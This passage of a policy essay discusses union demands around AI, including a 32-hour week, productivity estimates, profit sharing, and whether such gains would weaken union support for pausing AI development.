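Unions also want workers to share in what AI produces. Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers has pressed for a 32-hour week, and Axios notes that some AI enthusiasts think this could happen. To cut a 40-hour week to 32 without losing output or weekly pay, workers would have to produce 25 percent more per hour. Goldman Sachs expects a 15 percent gain, which would allow a week of about 35 hours, but only if workers received all of it.

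If AI eventually paid for the full reduction in working hours, and Congress also gave workers a share of the companies' profits, Fain would get much of what he asks for. But these changes would not make any lab test a model before training its successor, or stop an AI agent from attacking another company. They might also turn some unions against a pause, because their members would have more free time and money as long as AI kept improving. The AFT already faces a milder version of this problem because some teachers' pension funds own shares in AI companies.

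Money would not satisfy every union demand. A worker on a 32-hour week could still object to being watched in the bathroom, and actors want control over the use of their faces and voices as well as payment. Union members would also die in a catastrophe, and Randi Weingarten bases her case for a pause on that danger rather than on teachers' pay. But many unions have so far criticised AI mainly because of jobs and profits, and the West Coast dockers showed in 1960 that a union with such objections may settle for a good enough offer. Campaigners who want these unions to support a pause for long would have to convince their members that a catastrophe is a serious possibility.
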